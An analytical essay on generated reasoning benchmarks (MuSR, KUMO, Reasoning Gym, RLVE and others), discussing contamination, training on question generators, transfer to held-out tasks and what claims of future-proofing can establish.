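Sprague and colleagues had seven annotators, four of the paper's authors and three hired students, answer a sample of the items. Three people answered each item, and the table compares their majority answers with GPT-4's. Both the annotators and GPT-4 received instructions explaining the reasoning each task requires. One column shows GPT-4's results when it also saw a worked example.

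| Task | Guessing | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with one example | Human majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder mysteries | 50.0% | 80.4% | 86.0% | 94.1% |
| Object placement | 24.6% | 60.9% | 72.3% | 95.0% |
| Team allocation | 33.3% | 68.4% | 88.4% | 100.0% |

Most items therefore seem to have a sound answer, but the samples were small, with 34 murder mysteries, 40 object placements and 34 team allocations. The annotators' majority answer was correct on 32 of the 34 mysteries, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 98% for accuracy on the whole set. GPT-4 scored 86.0% when given one example, which is within that range, so the gap between people and GPT-4 is much clearer on object placement than on the mysteries. Four of the annotators had helped to design the test, although the best annotator was one of the students. An attempt to recruit crowd workers failed because many did badly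 in qualifying rounds, and some seemed to have ChatGPT write their explanations.

To find out whether the chapters and validators were necessary, the researchers generated 25 items per task with parts of the method switched off. Team allocation had never needed either part. For the murder mysteries, the table gives these results:

| Version | Words per story | Clues that reached the story | GPT-4's accuracy |
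|---|---|---|---|
| No chapters or validators | 428 | 67% | 60% |
| Chapters only | 924 | 93% | 60% |
| Chapters and validators | 900 | 95% | 84% |

Chapters clearly helped preserve the clues. Sprague and colleagues attribute GPT-4's low accuracy on the simpler versions to inconsistent or unsolvable stories. That is plausible, but the rise from 60% to 84% has a standard error of about 12 points. On object placement, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 78% to 65%, then 58%, as the researchers added the same two parts. A change in accuracy can come from clearer stories or from easier ones, and we can't tell which from GPT-4's scores alone. It would have been better to have people solve the simpler versions as well.

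### Learning the method from three examples

GPT-3.5 scored 40.4% on team allocation with instructions alone, 50.4% with one worked example, and 78.8% with three. Three examples can't have revealed the answers to 250 other items, so GPT-3.5 must have picked up how to handle this kind of item. Every team allocation story requires the same procedure, however different the characters are. Three examples helped less on the other tasks, raising scores from 61.6% to 68.4% on murder mysteries and from 46.9% to 58.2% on object placement.

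In one experiment, a model turned each team allocation story into skill and teamwork scores and wrote code to choose the best arrangement. This raised accuracy from 68.4% to 77.2% when the model was given no example, but with one example it did no better than reasoning in words. On object placement, choosing the most frequently mentioned location is right 35.9% of the time. That is nearly four standard errors above the 24.6% expected from guessing, so how often a story mentions a location is evidently a clue to the answer, although Sprague and colleagues describe the result as close to chance.

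*ABACUS* (2026) solves the murder mysteries with the same rule used to generate them. In one case, somebody poisons Murray with bleach, which both suspects, Gloria and Chris, could get. Gloria wanted revenge because Murray had leaked her choreography to a rival troupe. The story connects Chris only with an old report of a player who accidentally swallowed cleaning fluid. A Kimi model inferred a possible blackmail motive from the report and accused Chris. The *ABACUS* method instead has a model rate each suspect's means, opportunity and motive from 0 to 1, and a program adds up the ratings. Gloria gets 2.37 and Chris 1.55, so the program correctly picks Gloria. This shortcut works on every mystery because the generator always builds guilt from means, opportunity and motive.

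### A renewable test that stayed the same

Sprague and colleagues give two reasons to generate stories instead of collecting human-written ones. As models improve, a generator can produce longer stories with more complex reasoning, whereas replacing human-written mysteries is slow and expensive. Leaks are also less of a concern because the stories can be regenerated.

However, nobody seems to have released an official replacement for the original set. *ReHoPER* (October 2026) still used test sets of 250, 256 and 250 items. Making the items harder was also difficult in 2023. Trees with one or two levels worked best because GPT-4 often failed to write facts complex enough to break down further. Current models can probably build deeper trees, but someone would have to run the generator again with them.

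Spiesberger and colleagues regenerated MuSR stories to use as training data. They rebuilt stories from the original trees and from trees with one or more altered branches, which suggests that regeneration is practical. Their results also weaken the argument about leaks, because training on these stories helped Olmo 3 just as much with mysteries it hadn't seen. A model trained on the old mysteries would therefore have an advantage on a fresh set too.

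Published MuSR scores for the leading models of late 2026 are hard to find. There are newer results for TrueDetective, the human-written mysteries that Sprague and colleagues expected to be costly to replace. Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *AbductionBench*, tested eight language models on 50 of them, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest, at about 73%. GPT-4 had already reached 86% on MuSR's mysteries in 2023, but those have only two suspects. If *g* is the score from guessing, a rough correction is

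$$\text{share solved without guessing} = \frac{\text{score} - g}{1 - g}$$

This gives GPT-4 72% on MuSR and, with *g* at about 24%, gives Gemini 3.8 Flash 64% on TrueDetective. The human-written mysteries appear to have been harder all along, although with a sample of 50 the margin of error is more than ten points.

### Giving the writing model less to invent

In MuSR, GPT-4 invents most of the evidence. *RECON* (Arya, 2026) leaves only the prose to a language model. Code generates the events, evidence, contradictions and answers of each criminal, medical or financial case. Programs then check the times, names and evidence numbers in the finished text, and the model rewrites any passage that fails. Generating the whole case together in code can prevent contradictions like the one in Mack's story. But the model may still add sensory detail, so something misleading, such as a layer of dust,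 could pass the checks.

RECON has 24 case files of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens and 1,604 questions. On a sample of 200 questions, the majority of three human annotators agreed with the reference answer 86.3% of the time. Annotators flagged 13.2% of the questions as ambiguous, so deriving the answers in code doesn't ensure that the questions are clear to people. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, had the highest accuracy on the case files, at 22.4%. Models that received the underlying facts in structured form still answered only 54.6% correctly, so finding facts in a long text was just part of the difficulty.

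*Kierston & KierstonBench* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) replaces the story with records. Its program simulates the daily lives of about 125,000 residents of Allentown, Pennsylvania, and derives phone, bank and number-plate records from the simulation. A model has to search these records to work out who did what, without a list of suspects. Most of the 16 models tested couldn't do this, but a few frontier models solved most of the tasks. The benchmark came out in November 2026 and already leaves the best models limited room to improve.

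### Questions written from dated papers

Language models can also write questions from existing documents. If the documents are dated, testers can compare a model's scores on questions drawn from documents published before and after its training cutoff. For *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted between May 2023 and June 2025 on arXiv, a site where researchers share their work. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from some of these papers into 1,643 questions, each with a single answer that takes more than five steps to reach. One asks for an explicit bound on how long a certain kind of sequence can keep fluctuating.

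Eight models scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher on papers from after the cutoff, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 3.8. Their scores should have fallen if they benefited from remembering the earlier papers. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the models' results as independent even though they answered the same questions.

The researchers then removed five terms from each paper's summary to make fill-in-the-blank questions that otherwise keep the source's exact wording. Scores mostly fell after the cutoff. On papers from an earlier study, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 3.5 to 5.3 points. On 400 of the new papers, three other models lost 0.7 to 2.3 points, which could be chance given only about 2,000 blanks.

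Rewriting had a similar effect on other material. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on LiveCodeBench's newer programming problems, but the drop was no longer clear after o4-mini rewrote 400 problems without changing their solutions. On questions about dated news items from Wikipedia, rewriting reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop from 7.6 points to 5.0.

These results may mean that recall helps little with synthesised questions. A model that has stored a paper's wording can fill in a blank, but may get little help with a question that uses the same theorem differently. If so, synthesised questions would be a good choice for benchmarks. Alternatively, models may still benefit from having seen the papers, but synthesis may keep the comparison across the cutoff from showing it.

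Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers from the public training data of the open model OLMo 2 7B. They used influence functions, which estimate how the model's probability of an answer would change if one training document had been given slightly more weight. For each question, they ranked 10,000 sampled documents by influence. The source paper ranked first for 31 of the 40 fill-in-the-blank questions but only 7 of the 40 synthesised ones.

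This result favours the view that synthesis resists recall, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because a summary with five blanks is almost the same text as the original, and shared wording alone could give the source paper a high rank. The model had also trained on all 40 papers, whichever kind of question it received. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that contamination may be present even without a fall.

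Scores rose on the later questions, which recall can't explain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the growing number of papers may include more trivial ones, which lead to easier questions. If the earlier and later questions were equally hard, a flat trend would be good evidence that having seen the papers added little to the scores, but a trend towards easier questions could cancel out a real benefit from recall. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the papers and one without, and compare their scores on the same synthesised questions.

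### Measuring novelty and diversity

Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSynth*, propose a way to measure how different a new benchmark is from an old one without testing any models. They turn each question into an embedding and treat each benchmark as a cloud of points. If *p* is the density of the old cloud and *q* the density of the new one, then

$$\text{novelty} = \int q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,dx, \qquad \text{diversity} = -\int q(x)\,\log q(x)\,dx$$

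Novelty is high when the new questions lie where old questions are rare. Diversity is high when the new questions are widely spread.

Nobody knows the true densities, so Garg and colleagues estimate them from the distances between neighbouring questions. Suppose the embeddings have ten dimensions, the two sets are about the same size, and every new question is twice as far from its nearby old questions as from its nearby new ones. The estimated novelty is then about 10 × log 2, or 6.9. Among existing programming tests, HumanEval had low novelty compared with MBPP, which contains similar exercises, while problems from the coding site LeetCode had high novelty, as expected.

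These measures help spot a new test that closely repeats an old one, but they compare it with one chosen benchmark, not with everything a model has trained on. Two problems whose embeddings are far apart may also need the same algorithm. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their work doesn't directly solve contamination.

They also built a generator in which GPT-4o alters or combines existing Python problems. It writes a solution and tests for each new problem, runs them and uses the results to correct them. The generator discards any problem whose solution still fails the tests. It seems to have kept only 163 of about 1,000 candidates based on LeetCode. The paper's table labels 163 as the number removed, but the published pass rates fit a test of 163 items. Human reviewers judged 96% to 98% of the problems they sampled to be correct.

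Discarding failed problems made the sets less novel, probably because GPT-4o had more trouble with unfamiliar ones. Favouring candidates that differed most from existing problems increased diversity but made the test easier. On problems based on MBPP, o4-mini's score rose from 70% to 77%. Most models also gained 5 to 15 points when GPT-4o rewrote the questions to cover unusual inputs, so many of their earlier failures came from requirements that the questions had left out.

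### When the writing model takes the test

InfoSynth's filter can favour GPT-4o, the model that writes the questions. A problem is kept only if GPT-4o can solve it, so it has an advantage over an equally capable model that fails on different problems. A filter can also put models at a disadvantage, as when Humanity's Last Exam kept the questions that existing models got wrong.

Habits shared by related models are harder to remove than a filter. A model may interpret an ambiguous clue the same way as the related model that wrote it, or accept a doubtful answer that resembles its own. In the study of dated papers, o4-mini wrote the questions, graded the answers and took the test. It had the highest physics scores, 36.8% before its cutoff and 40.5% after, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 33.3% and 39.2%. However, o4-mini may have been the best of the eight models at physics. The comparison across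 the cutoff is less exposed to this problem because any advantage from shared habits should apply to both periods.

One way to separate ability from a writer's advantage is to have two models each write a set of items and then take both sets. If *s<sub>A</sub>*(*B*) is model *A*'s score on the items that model *B* wrote, then

$$\text{home advantage} = [s_A(A) - s_B(A)] - [s_A(B) - s_B(B)]$$

This calculation cancels out any general difference in ability between the models and any difference in difficulty that affects both equally. It is possible because Sprague and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write 50 murder mysteries. GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 80.4 − 61.6 = 18.8 points on its own stories and by 80.0 − 62.0 = 18.0 points on GPT-3.5's. The home advantage is therefore 0.8 points, but with so few stories its standard error is nearly 10 points. Both models also come from OpenAI, so the calculation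 can't detect an advantage they might share over other companies' models.

The stories also differed in quality, despite their similar scores. GPT-3.5 produced some good stories, but many had major flaws in their trees. The generator's checks accepted one tree in which the conclusion that Tessa and Melody were alone in the kitchen at the time of the murder rested on Tessa's life insurance and Melody's job as a police officer.

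If several unrelated models each wrote an equal share of a benchmark, it would be easier to detect whether a model scores higher on its own stories, especially if testers reported scores separately for each writer. This wasn't practical for MuSR, because Llama 2 70B and Mixtral couldn't follow the instructions for building a tree. Many more models could probably do it now. Including some stories written by people would also help reveal habits that the models share.

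## Training on the question generator

A generator that produces fresh questions for a test can produce just as many for training, and the program that checks the answers can mark them automatically. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which taught DeepSeek-R1 to reason, needs a supply of questions that can be marked this way. Although fresh questions stop a model from recalling answers it has seen, it can still practise one kind of question until it can solve almost any new instance.

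The main objection to the idea that generated benchmarks resist contamination is that models can be trained on the question generator. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, present a library of more than 100 generators with checking programs, meant for both training and testing. They state that the library removes concerns about memorisation because no two instances are identical. However, a model can still improve by practising on other questions from the same generator. Even a little practice can raise scores a lot. Three worked examples raised GPT-3.5's score on MuSR's team allocations by 38 points.

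### How a model practises on a generator

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, describe a training system with 400 generators. Each has a question template, a program that fills it in and a program that scores the answers. With the generator for sorting problems, one round of training goes roughly as follows:

1. The generator picks a difficulty level, which sets the length of the list, and asks the model to sort, say, 7, 2, 9, 4.
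2. The model makes several attempts, each with its own written reasoning.
3. The checking program gives 1 point for 2, 4, 7, 9 and 0 for anything else.
4. The training program compares each attempt with the average for the group and adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely.

In simplified form, the strength and direction of the adjustment for attempt *i* depend on

$$a_i = r_i - \text{average reward of the group}$$

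where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the attempt's reward. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Difficulty therefore matters a great deal. If the model solves a question with probability *p* on each of *k* independent attempts, the chance of a useful mixture of right and wrong answers is

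$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, the chance that eight attempts include both right and wrong answers is 99% when *p* is 0.5, but only 8% when *p* is 0.99 or 0.01. Benchmark makers add a difficulty parameter to keep a test hard, and Zeng and colleagues use one to keep training questions useful. They start every generator at its easiest level and add a harder one whenever the model gets at least 90% right at the current maximum. They also drop the easiest levels once the range becomes too wide. When they kept the sorting problems at a fixed, low difficulty instead, the share of useful questions eventually fell to zero.

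A program can sometimes check an answer without being able to solve the problem. A Sudoku generator can start with a complete grid, hide some of the digits and check the model's answer against the rules. For calculus, a program can pick a function, differentiate it and ask the model to integrate the result. Developers can therefore train models on some problems that would take their own software far too long to solve.

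### Learning the game instead of the levels

Researchers studied this problem in video games before it became important for language models. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple games in which a program creates the levels. Cobbe and colleagues trained game-playing programs, called agents, on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game, then tested them on new levels.

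In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, adding levels past a certain point also improved performance on the training levels, perhaps because easier levels prepared the agents for harder ones.

In another experiment, the agents always played the levels in the same order. They became competent at the first several, but randomizing the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

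In Procgen, testing an agent on new levels shows when it has learned only the 100 levels it trained on. But a developer with the level generator can produce 10,000 levels as easily as 100, and an agent trained on that many may play new levels about as well as old ones. If so, it has learned the game, but new levels of the same game can't show whether it has learned anything else.

François Chollet made a similar argument about one of these games, CoinRun, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced ARC. He distinguished local generalisation, the ability to handle new examples of a known task, from broad generalisation, the ability to handle tasks that the system had not encountered and its developers had not foreseen. New CoinRun levels test only local generalisation, and developers can use the level generator to produce as much training data as they like. He wanted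 a test to be "a game for which it is not possible to practice in advance".

Chollet argued that if one fixed program had generated all of ARC's puzzles, a developer could solve the whole test by working out that program's rules. These would probably be fairly simple, because somebody had to write them down. For that reason, people wrote most of the puzzles by hand, which makes them more varied and less likely to share a shortcut.

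He also imagined a system that stores every situation it has seen, together with the right action, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited training data, such a system could do well at any video game without being able to do anything else. The example is less convincing for puzzles, because changing one digit in a Sudoku can change much of the solution, and a generator may produce far too many grids to store. A model that reliably solves new grids has probably learned something closer to a procedure. The argument about working out the generator's rules still applies to puzzles, because a model can pass the test by learning a procedure that fits those rules.

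Making puzzles by hand has not prevented training on similar ones for long. *ARC-GEN* (2025) presents a program that generates puzzles like ARC's, and training on similar puzzles may have contributed to the high scores on the first two versions of ARC-AGI.

### Gains beyond the practised questions

A high score earned by training on a question generator is less misleading the more the training also improves the model at other tasks. Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on several tasks from one category and tested it on another task from that category. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 16.7% in algebra and from 89.7% to 96.0% in arithmetic, but only from 40.3% to 42.3% in the category they call cognition. They ran each test three times on 50 problems, so the gain in cognition is about three more correct answers out of 150.

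They also trained the model on one category and tested it on others. The table shows some of the largest gains and three of the losses.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Logic | Cognition | 11.6% | 24.9% |
| Logic | Games | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Algebra | ARC-style puzzles | 6.5% | 4.2% |
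| Games | ARC-style puzzles | 6.5% | 4.3% |

Stojanovski and colleagues take the gains as strong evidence of transferable reasoning skills. The model may have learned to work more carefully through any problem. But a 22-point gain in algebra from playing games is surprising, and some of it may come from learning how to present an answer. The training gave extra reward for correct formatting, which the model learned quickly. The published scores exclude that reward, but scoring programs normally mark a response wrong when they can't find an answer in it. Training another copy of the model on formatting alone would show how much of the gain came from formatting.

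The results on ordinary benchmarks are more modest. After training on generated mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct each gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, which could be chance because the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points. Llama's 1.1-point gain on MATH could also be chance, but Qwen's 9.7-point gain is too large for that. However, Wu and colleagues found that a related Qwen2.5 model improved on MATH-500 even when trained with random rewards, so it isn't clear how much of Qwen's gain came from what it learned from the generated problems.

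Zeng and colleagues tested more carefully whether training on some generators helps with others. They set aside 50 of their 400 generators, drew 50 problems from each, and trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the remaining generators. All four models became more accurate on the withheld generators with each increase in the number of training generators. A single generator can produce an unlimited number of problems, so the improvement must have come from the variety of problems rather than their quantity.

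The withheld generators were drawn at random from a collection that one team had written, often by adapting programming contest problems and familiar puzzles. Some probably closely resembled generators among the 256. Zeng and colleagues also used only one series of nested sets, so the results for the smallest sets depend partly on which generators happened to be in them.

Training on all 400 generators also helped on six ordinary benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gained an average of 3.4 points, while continuing its previous training added only 0.5 points despite using more than three times as much computation. This comparison favours the generators, because the model had already stopped improving on its old data. In a fairer comparison, which used the same set-up for both datasets, a different model of the same size scored about 2 points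 higher after training on the generators than on DeepMath-103K, a large set of mathematics problems.

Studies from the second half of 2026 also find that training transfers unevenly to other tasks. *GlyphBench* (2026) reports that training one model on 100 generated games improved several kinds of reasoning across 31 outside tasks, and that training on games transferred better than training on mathematics or code. *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark of spatial puzzles, reports weaker transfer. Researchers trained five versions of a model, each on four of five kinds of puzzle, and tested them on three further tasks. Accuracy hardly changed on three-dimensional mazes. On another task it fell from 19.6% to between 0.4% and 6.5%, and on the third it started at 0.1% and reached 8.4% at best.

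Mastering a generator doesn't seem to improve performance on other tasks more than partial success does. *Reasoning Core* (2026) trained a very small model, with 360 million parameters, separately on each of 95 tasks from Reasoning Gym. The model nearly mastered six tasks and made little or no progress on 45. Training transferred best to other tasks when the model's final score on the training task was in the middle range. The paper suggests that a model can master some tasks by learning a narrow range of possible outputs. A near-perfect score on one generator may therefore be weak evidence of what else a model has learned.

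### Giving every model the same practice

If testers can't prevent training on a benchmark's type of question, they can try to equalise it across models. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines this kind of training, whether or not it includes the benchmark's own items. Developers may do it deliberately, for example by adding questions and answers to the first phase of training, or indirectly, by choosing the mix of training text that gives the best benchmark scores. The researchers regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

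They compared 56 open models trained before and after November 2023, when developers had begun to describe such practices in their reports. To allow for differences in the amount of computation used for training, they fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computation used in the first phase of training and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. Accuracy stays at the guessing level until log *C* passes *c<sub>e</sub>* and then rises at the rate *α*. The important number is *θ*, the average advantage of a newer model over an older one trained with the same computation. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

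The researchers then trained all 56 models on the same practice questions. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the practice, which suggests that the newer ones had already trained heavily on similar questions.

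After the practice, models trained with more computation still scored higher, and computation predicted the scores even better than before, which suggests that the practice did not level out real differences. When the researchers gave the practice to only some of the older models, those models gained leads of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' leads. The leads disappeared once all the models had practised.

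They also separated the effect of practice from that of leaked answers by changing the form of two other tests, ARC Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag (common sense). Both tests are normally scored by which answer a model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, and in that form newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12 and 11 points. The questions and answers were the same in both forms, so the newer models probably led because they were better at multiple choice, not because they had memorised the answers.

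Giving models the same practice can change which one looks best. Before this practice, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models beat the Llama 2 and Pythia families on both MMLU and GSM8K, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, none of the three families was clearly better than the others for a given amount of computation.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured how well two benchmarks agree with Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 if they rank all the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Without ties,

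$$\text{share of model pairs ranked in the same order} = \frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

The average *τ* rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after each model was trained on each benchmark's training set, so two benchmarks would agree on about 88% of model pairs instead of 76%. Zhang and colleagues describe the score after training as a measure of a model's potential. It is useful to someone who plans to train a model further for a particular job, but someone who will use the model without further training needs the ordinary score.

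Suitable practice questions can be hard to find, and the choice of questions affects the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one model on samples of 1,000 problems from four collections, and its score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points. They propose letting the model practise on the test questions themselves, without the answers. After training on a single solved example, the model attempts each question many times and receives a reward when its answer matches its most common answer to that question.

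In the reported scores, models that developers had trained specifically for reasoning beat their base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by an average of 27 points. After every model was given the same practice, the lead almost vanished, though models trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions kept an advantage. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. But their procedure may instead have quickly taught the base model to reason better. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had also seen much of MATH-500, so the practice may have helped it recall memorized answers, although the gap also shrank on other tests and for some Llama models.

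A public generator would make it easier to give every model equal practice, because it can supply them all with the same new problems in the right format. Testers could then generate the final test from new seeds. They would need to be able to train the models, which outsiders often can't do with closed ones.

### Public and private seeds

A generator also makes it easy to check whether leaked instances raise scores. Its owner publishes the questions and answers from some random seeds and keeps other seeds private. If later models do better on the published instances than on the private ones, they have probably learned particular answers. One such experiment began in May 2026 with four scientific data-analysis tasks. It uses four public seeds and four private ones, and the public data is deliberately easy for web crawlers to find. There can be no result until developers have trained new models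 on web text collected since then.

With four tasks and four seeds, each set has only 16 instances. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 25 points across instances, the difference between the two sets' averages has a standard error of about 9 points. A leak would have to raise scores by roughly 17 points to stand out from chance, though more seeds would make smaller leaks detectable.

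Even a larger experiment comparing scores on public and private instances couldn't show whether a model had been trained on the generator's output. Suppose a developer runs the generator with a million other seeds and trains a model on the results, raising its score on both sets from 50% to 80%. The comparison would show no difference, because the training raised both scores equally. The comparison can detect recall of published instances, and finding none would support the claim that fresh instances prevent such recall.

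### When practice is the point

One defence of generated benchmarks, which Srivastava and colleagues make for BeyondBench, is that a model that solves every new instance has learned a real skill. For example, a model that can sort any list has learned to sort, no matter how many lists it practised on.

The reply is strongest when the test uses the task the user cares about. A company that wants a model to check invoices can generate a million invoices, train on them and test on new ones. If the generated invoices resemble its real ones, a high score is the evidence the company needs. Chollet accepts this, and calls adding more data a fair strategy when the goal is skill at a particular task.

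Training on generated problems can also build skills that carry over to very different tasks, and such gains are not just contamination. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) reports that a model trained this way also improved on outside tests of travel planning and software tool use. In a simulated shop, the model completed all five runs without going bankrupt and did 3.4 times as well on average as the original model. Each run took more than 1,000 turns, far longer than the training problems.

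The reply is weaker when people use a puzzle to measure something broader. Few people need a model to solve the Tower of Hanoi, but researchers use it in tests because they hope it shows how well a model can plan. If one model has practised the puzzle and another hasn't, the first may score higher even if it is worse at other planning tasks.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers didn't ban such training, and it became common. The comparison works for a race, where everyone wants to find the fastest runner on the day, but it is less helpful for someone who wants to use the results to predict the best swimmer.

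### Testing for wider skill

The most direct way to separate narrow practice from wider skill is to withhold whole generators from training. Researchers measure how much the model improves on new instances from the trained generators and on instances from the withheld ones. They can then calculate

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{gain on withheld generators}}{\text{gain on trained generators}}$$

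If accuracy rises from 40% to 90% on the generators used in training and from 40% to 55% on withheld ones, transfer is 15/50, or 30%. Anyone who judged the model's general progress by the training generators would greatly overestimate it.

The result depends on how much the withheld generators differ from the training ones. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* groups them by distance from the training problems. The model's average score rose by 0.56 on held-out problems from the families it had trained on and by 0.63 on the closest new group, which contained new families of optimisation problems. It rose by only 0.24 and 0.16 on two more distant groups, which changed the kind of decision or restricted how the model could gather information. The gains on the three new groups were 113%, 43% and 29% of the gain on the training families, but these percentages are rough because the groups may have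 left different amounts of room for improvement. A single withheld test still isn't enough, since the closest group alone would have suggested that the training worked equally well everywhere.

Researchers can also leave combinations of rules out of the training data. Suppose a generator writes shopping problems that involve discounts, taxes and currency conversion. A model could train on problems that combine discounts with taxes and taxes with conversion, then be tested on problems that combine discounts with conversion. It has practised every rule, so failure on the new combination suggests that it learned to handle only familiar pairs. The new pair might also be harder, so researchers can train three copies of the model, each with a different pair left out, and compare each copy's score on its missing pair with the other two copies' scores on that pair.

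Researchers can also test sizes beyond the training range. A correct sorting procedure works on a list of any length, whereas a model that has learned only to handle lists of up to 20 numbers may fail at 40. Some decline is normal because longer problems offer more chances to slip. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the length, and each step is equally likely to go wrong, a model that scores *s* at length *n* should score about

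$$s^{\,m/n}$$

at length *m*. A model that sorts 95% of 20-number lists correctly should therefore manage about 0.95<sup>2</sup>, or 90%, at 40 numbers. A score of 88% would fit a procedure that works at any length, while 30% would suggest that the model's method depends on the sizes it has practised. For a puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, *m* and *n* should count moves instead of disks.

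All three designs are easiest to carry out when the same researchers train and test the model, because they know what it was trained on. With a commercial model, outsiders usually don't know which generators, combinations or sizes its developer used. They can write a new generator after the model's training cutoff, but it may still resemble one the developer already had. Once the new generator is public, other developers can train on it too.

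## What a claim of future-proofing can establish

A public generator can keep supplying new questions even after developers have trained on its output. But people who call a benchmark future-proof usually mean more than that. The label can refer to at least five claims, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to the others.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
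| The items are new | Seeds chosen after the training cutoff, from a generator with many distinct instances | Exact repeats, or seeds that were already public |
| The kind of item is new to the model | Training records that contain nothing similar | Training on the same generator or a close relative |
| Difficulty can be raised | Accuracy that falls as the setting goes up, on items that still have a solution | Flat or rising accuracy, or unsolvable items |
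| Harder items test the same skill | The same kinds of mistake at every level | New causes of failure, such as running out of space to answer |
| Scores from different versions are comparable | Enough shared items or shared models to link the versions | No link, or shared items that have leaked |

Sprague and colleagues argue for MuSR on the grounds that its stories can be regenerated and made longer as models improve. That argument covers only two of the five points, new items and rising difficulty. Akhtar and colleagues' survey settles none of them, because it records whether a benchmark uses templates or synthetic items but not whether anyone renews them.

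### From unseen questions to reasoning

Lin and colleagues argue that KUMO's results strongly indicate real reasoning, because the games are "entirely unseen during training". If the games are new, a model cannot have memorised their answers. But the argument also assumes that a model can solve an unseen question only by reasoning. That assumption would be false if a model could use a practised routine that works only on one kind of question.

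KUMO's own training experiment comes close to producing such a routine. Lin and colleagues divided the medical games into two halves whose diseases had no tests in common. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, on examples of perfect play from one half. The trained models did well on games from both halves. They did much worse on the same kind of game about chemistry, education or music, and were close to guessing on the fantasy games. Training on hard games helped with easy ones, but there was little benefit in the other direction.

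The paper presents this as evidence that KUMO resists overfitting, since its makers planned to change the settings every two months. That conclusion is fair for small models trained on one setting. But a developer could use the public code to train a much larger model on all 100 settings, and Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that such variety would help the model with new settings. The experiment also weakens the argument about reasoning, because the trained models succeeded with diseases they had not practised on, but their skill didn't extend to the same puzzle about a different subject.

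Whether the conclusion follows also depends on what "reasoning" means. Lin and colleagues define it as using evidence, arguments and logic to reach conclusions. By that definition, a model that consults the guidebook and rules out diseases is reasoning, however often it has practised. The missing premise is then only that the model is using the guidebook. Testers could check this by changing which disease a result rules out and seeing whether the model's answer changes too. Lin and colleagues mention that KUMO could become a test with counterfactual rules of this kind.

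Many readers will take "genuine reasoning" to mean handling an unfamiliar kind of problem. Claiming that a model can do this requires evidence that the kind of game was new to it. Researchers who control the training can get that evidence by withholding whole generators from the training data.

KUMO's scores also correlate with scores on other recent benchmarks, in some cases above 0.9. But the 23 models range from 3-billion-parameter models to some of the strongest of their time, and almost any two tests of ability would rank such a mixed group similarly. The correlation is a good sign that KUMO isn't measuring something unusual, but it can't show whether a model worked out its answers or applied a practised method.

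### Length and reliability

Adding steps is the easiest way to make generated questions harder. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *r*, independently of the others, and one mistake spoils the answer. On a problem with *d* steps,

$$\text{accuracy} = r^d$$

A model with per-step accuracy *r* = 0.99 solves 90% of 10-step problems but only 37% of 100-step problems, so lengthening the problems restores plenty of headroom. A better model with *r* = 0.999 solves 90% of the 100-step problems, and the benchmark's owner has to lengthen them to 1,000 steps to bring accuracy back down to 37%.

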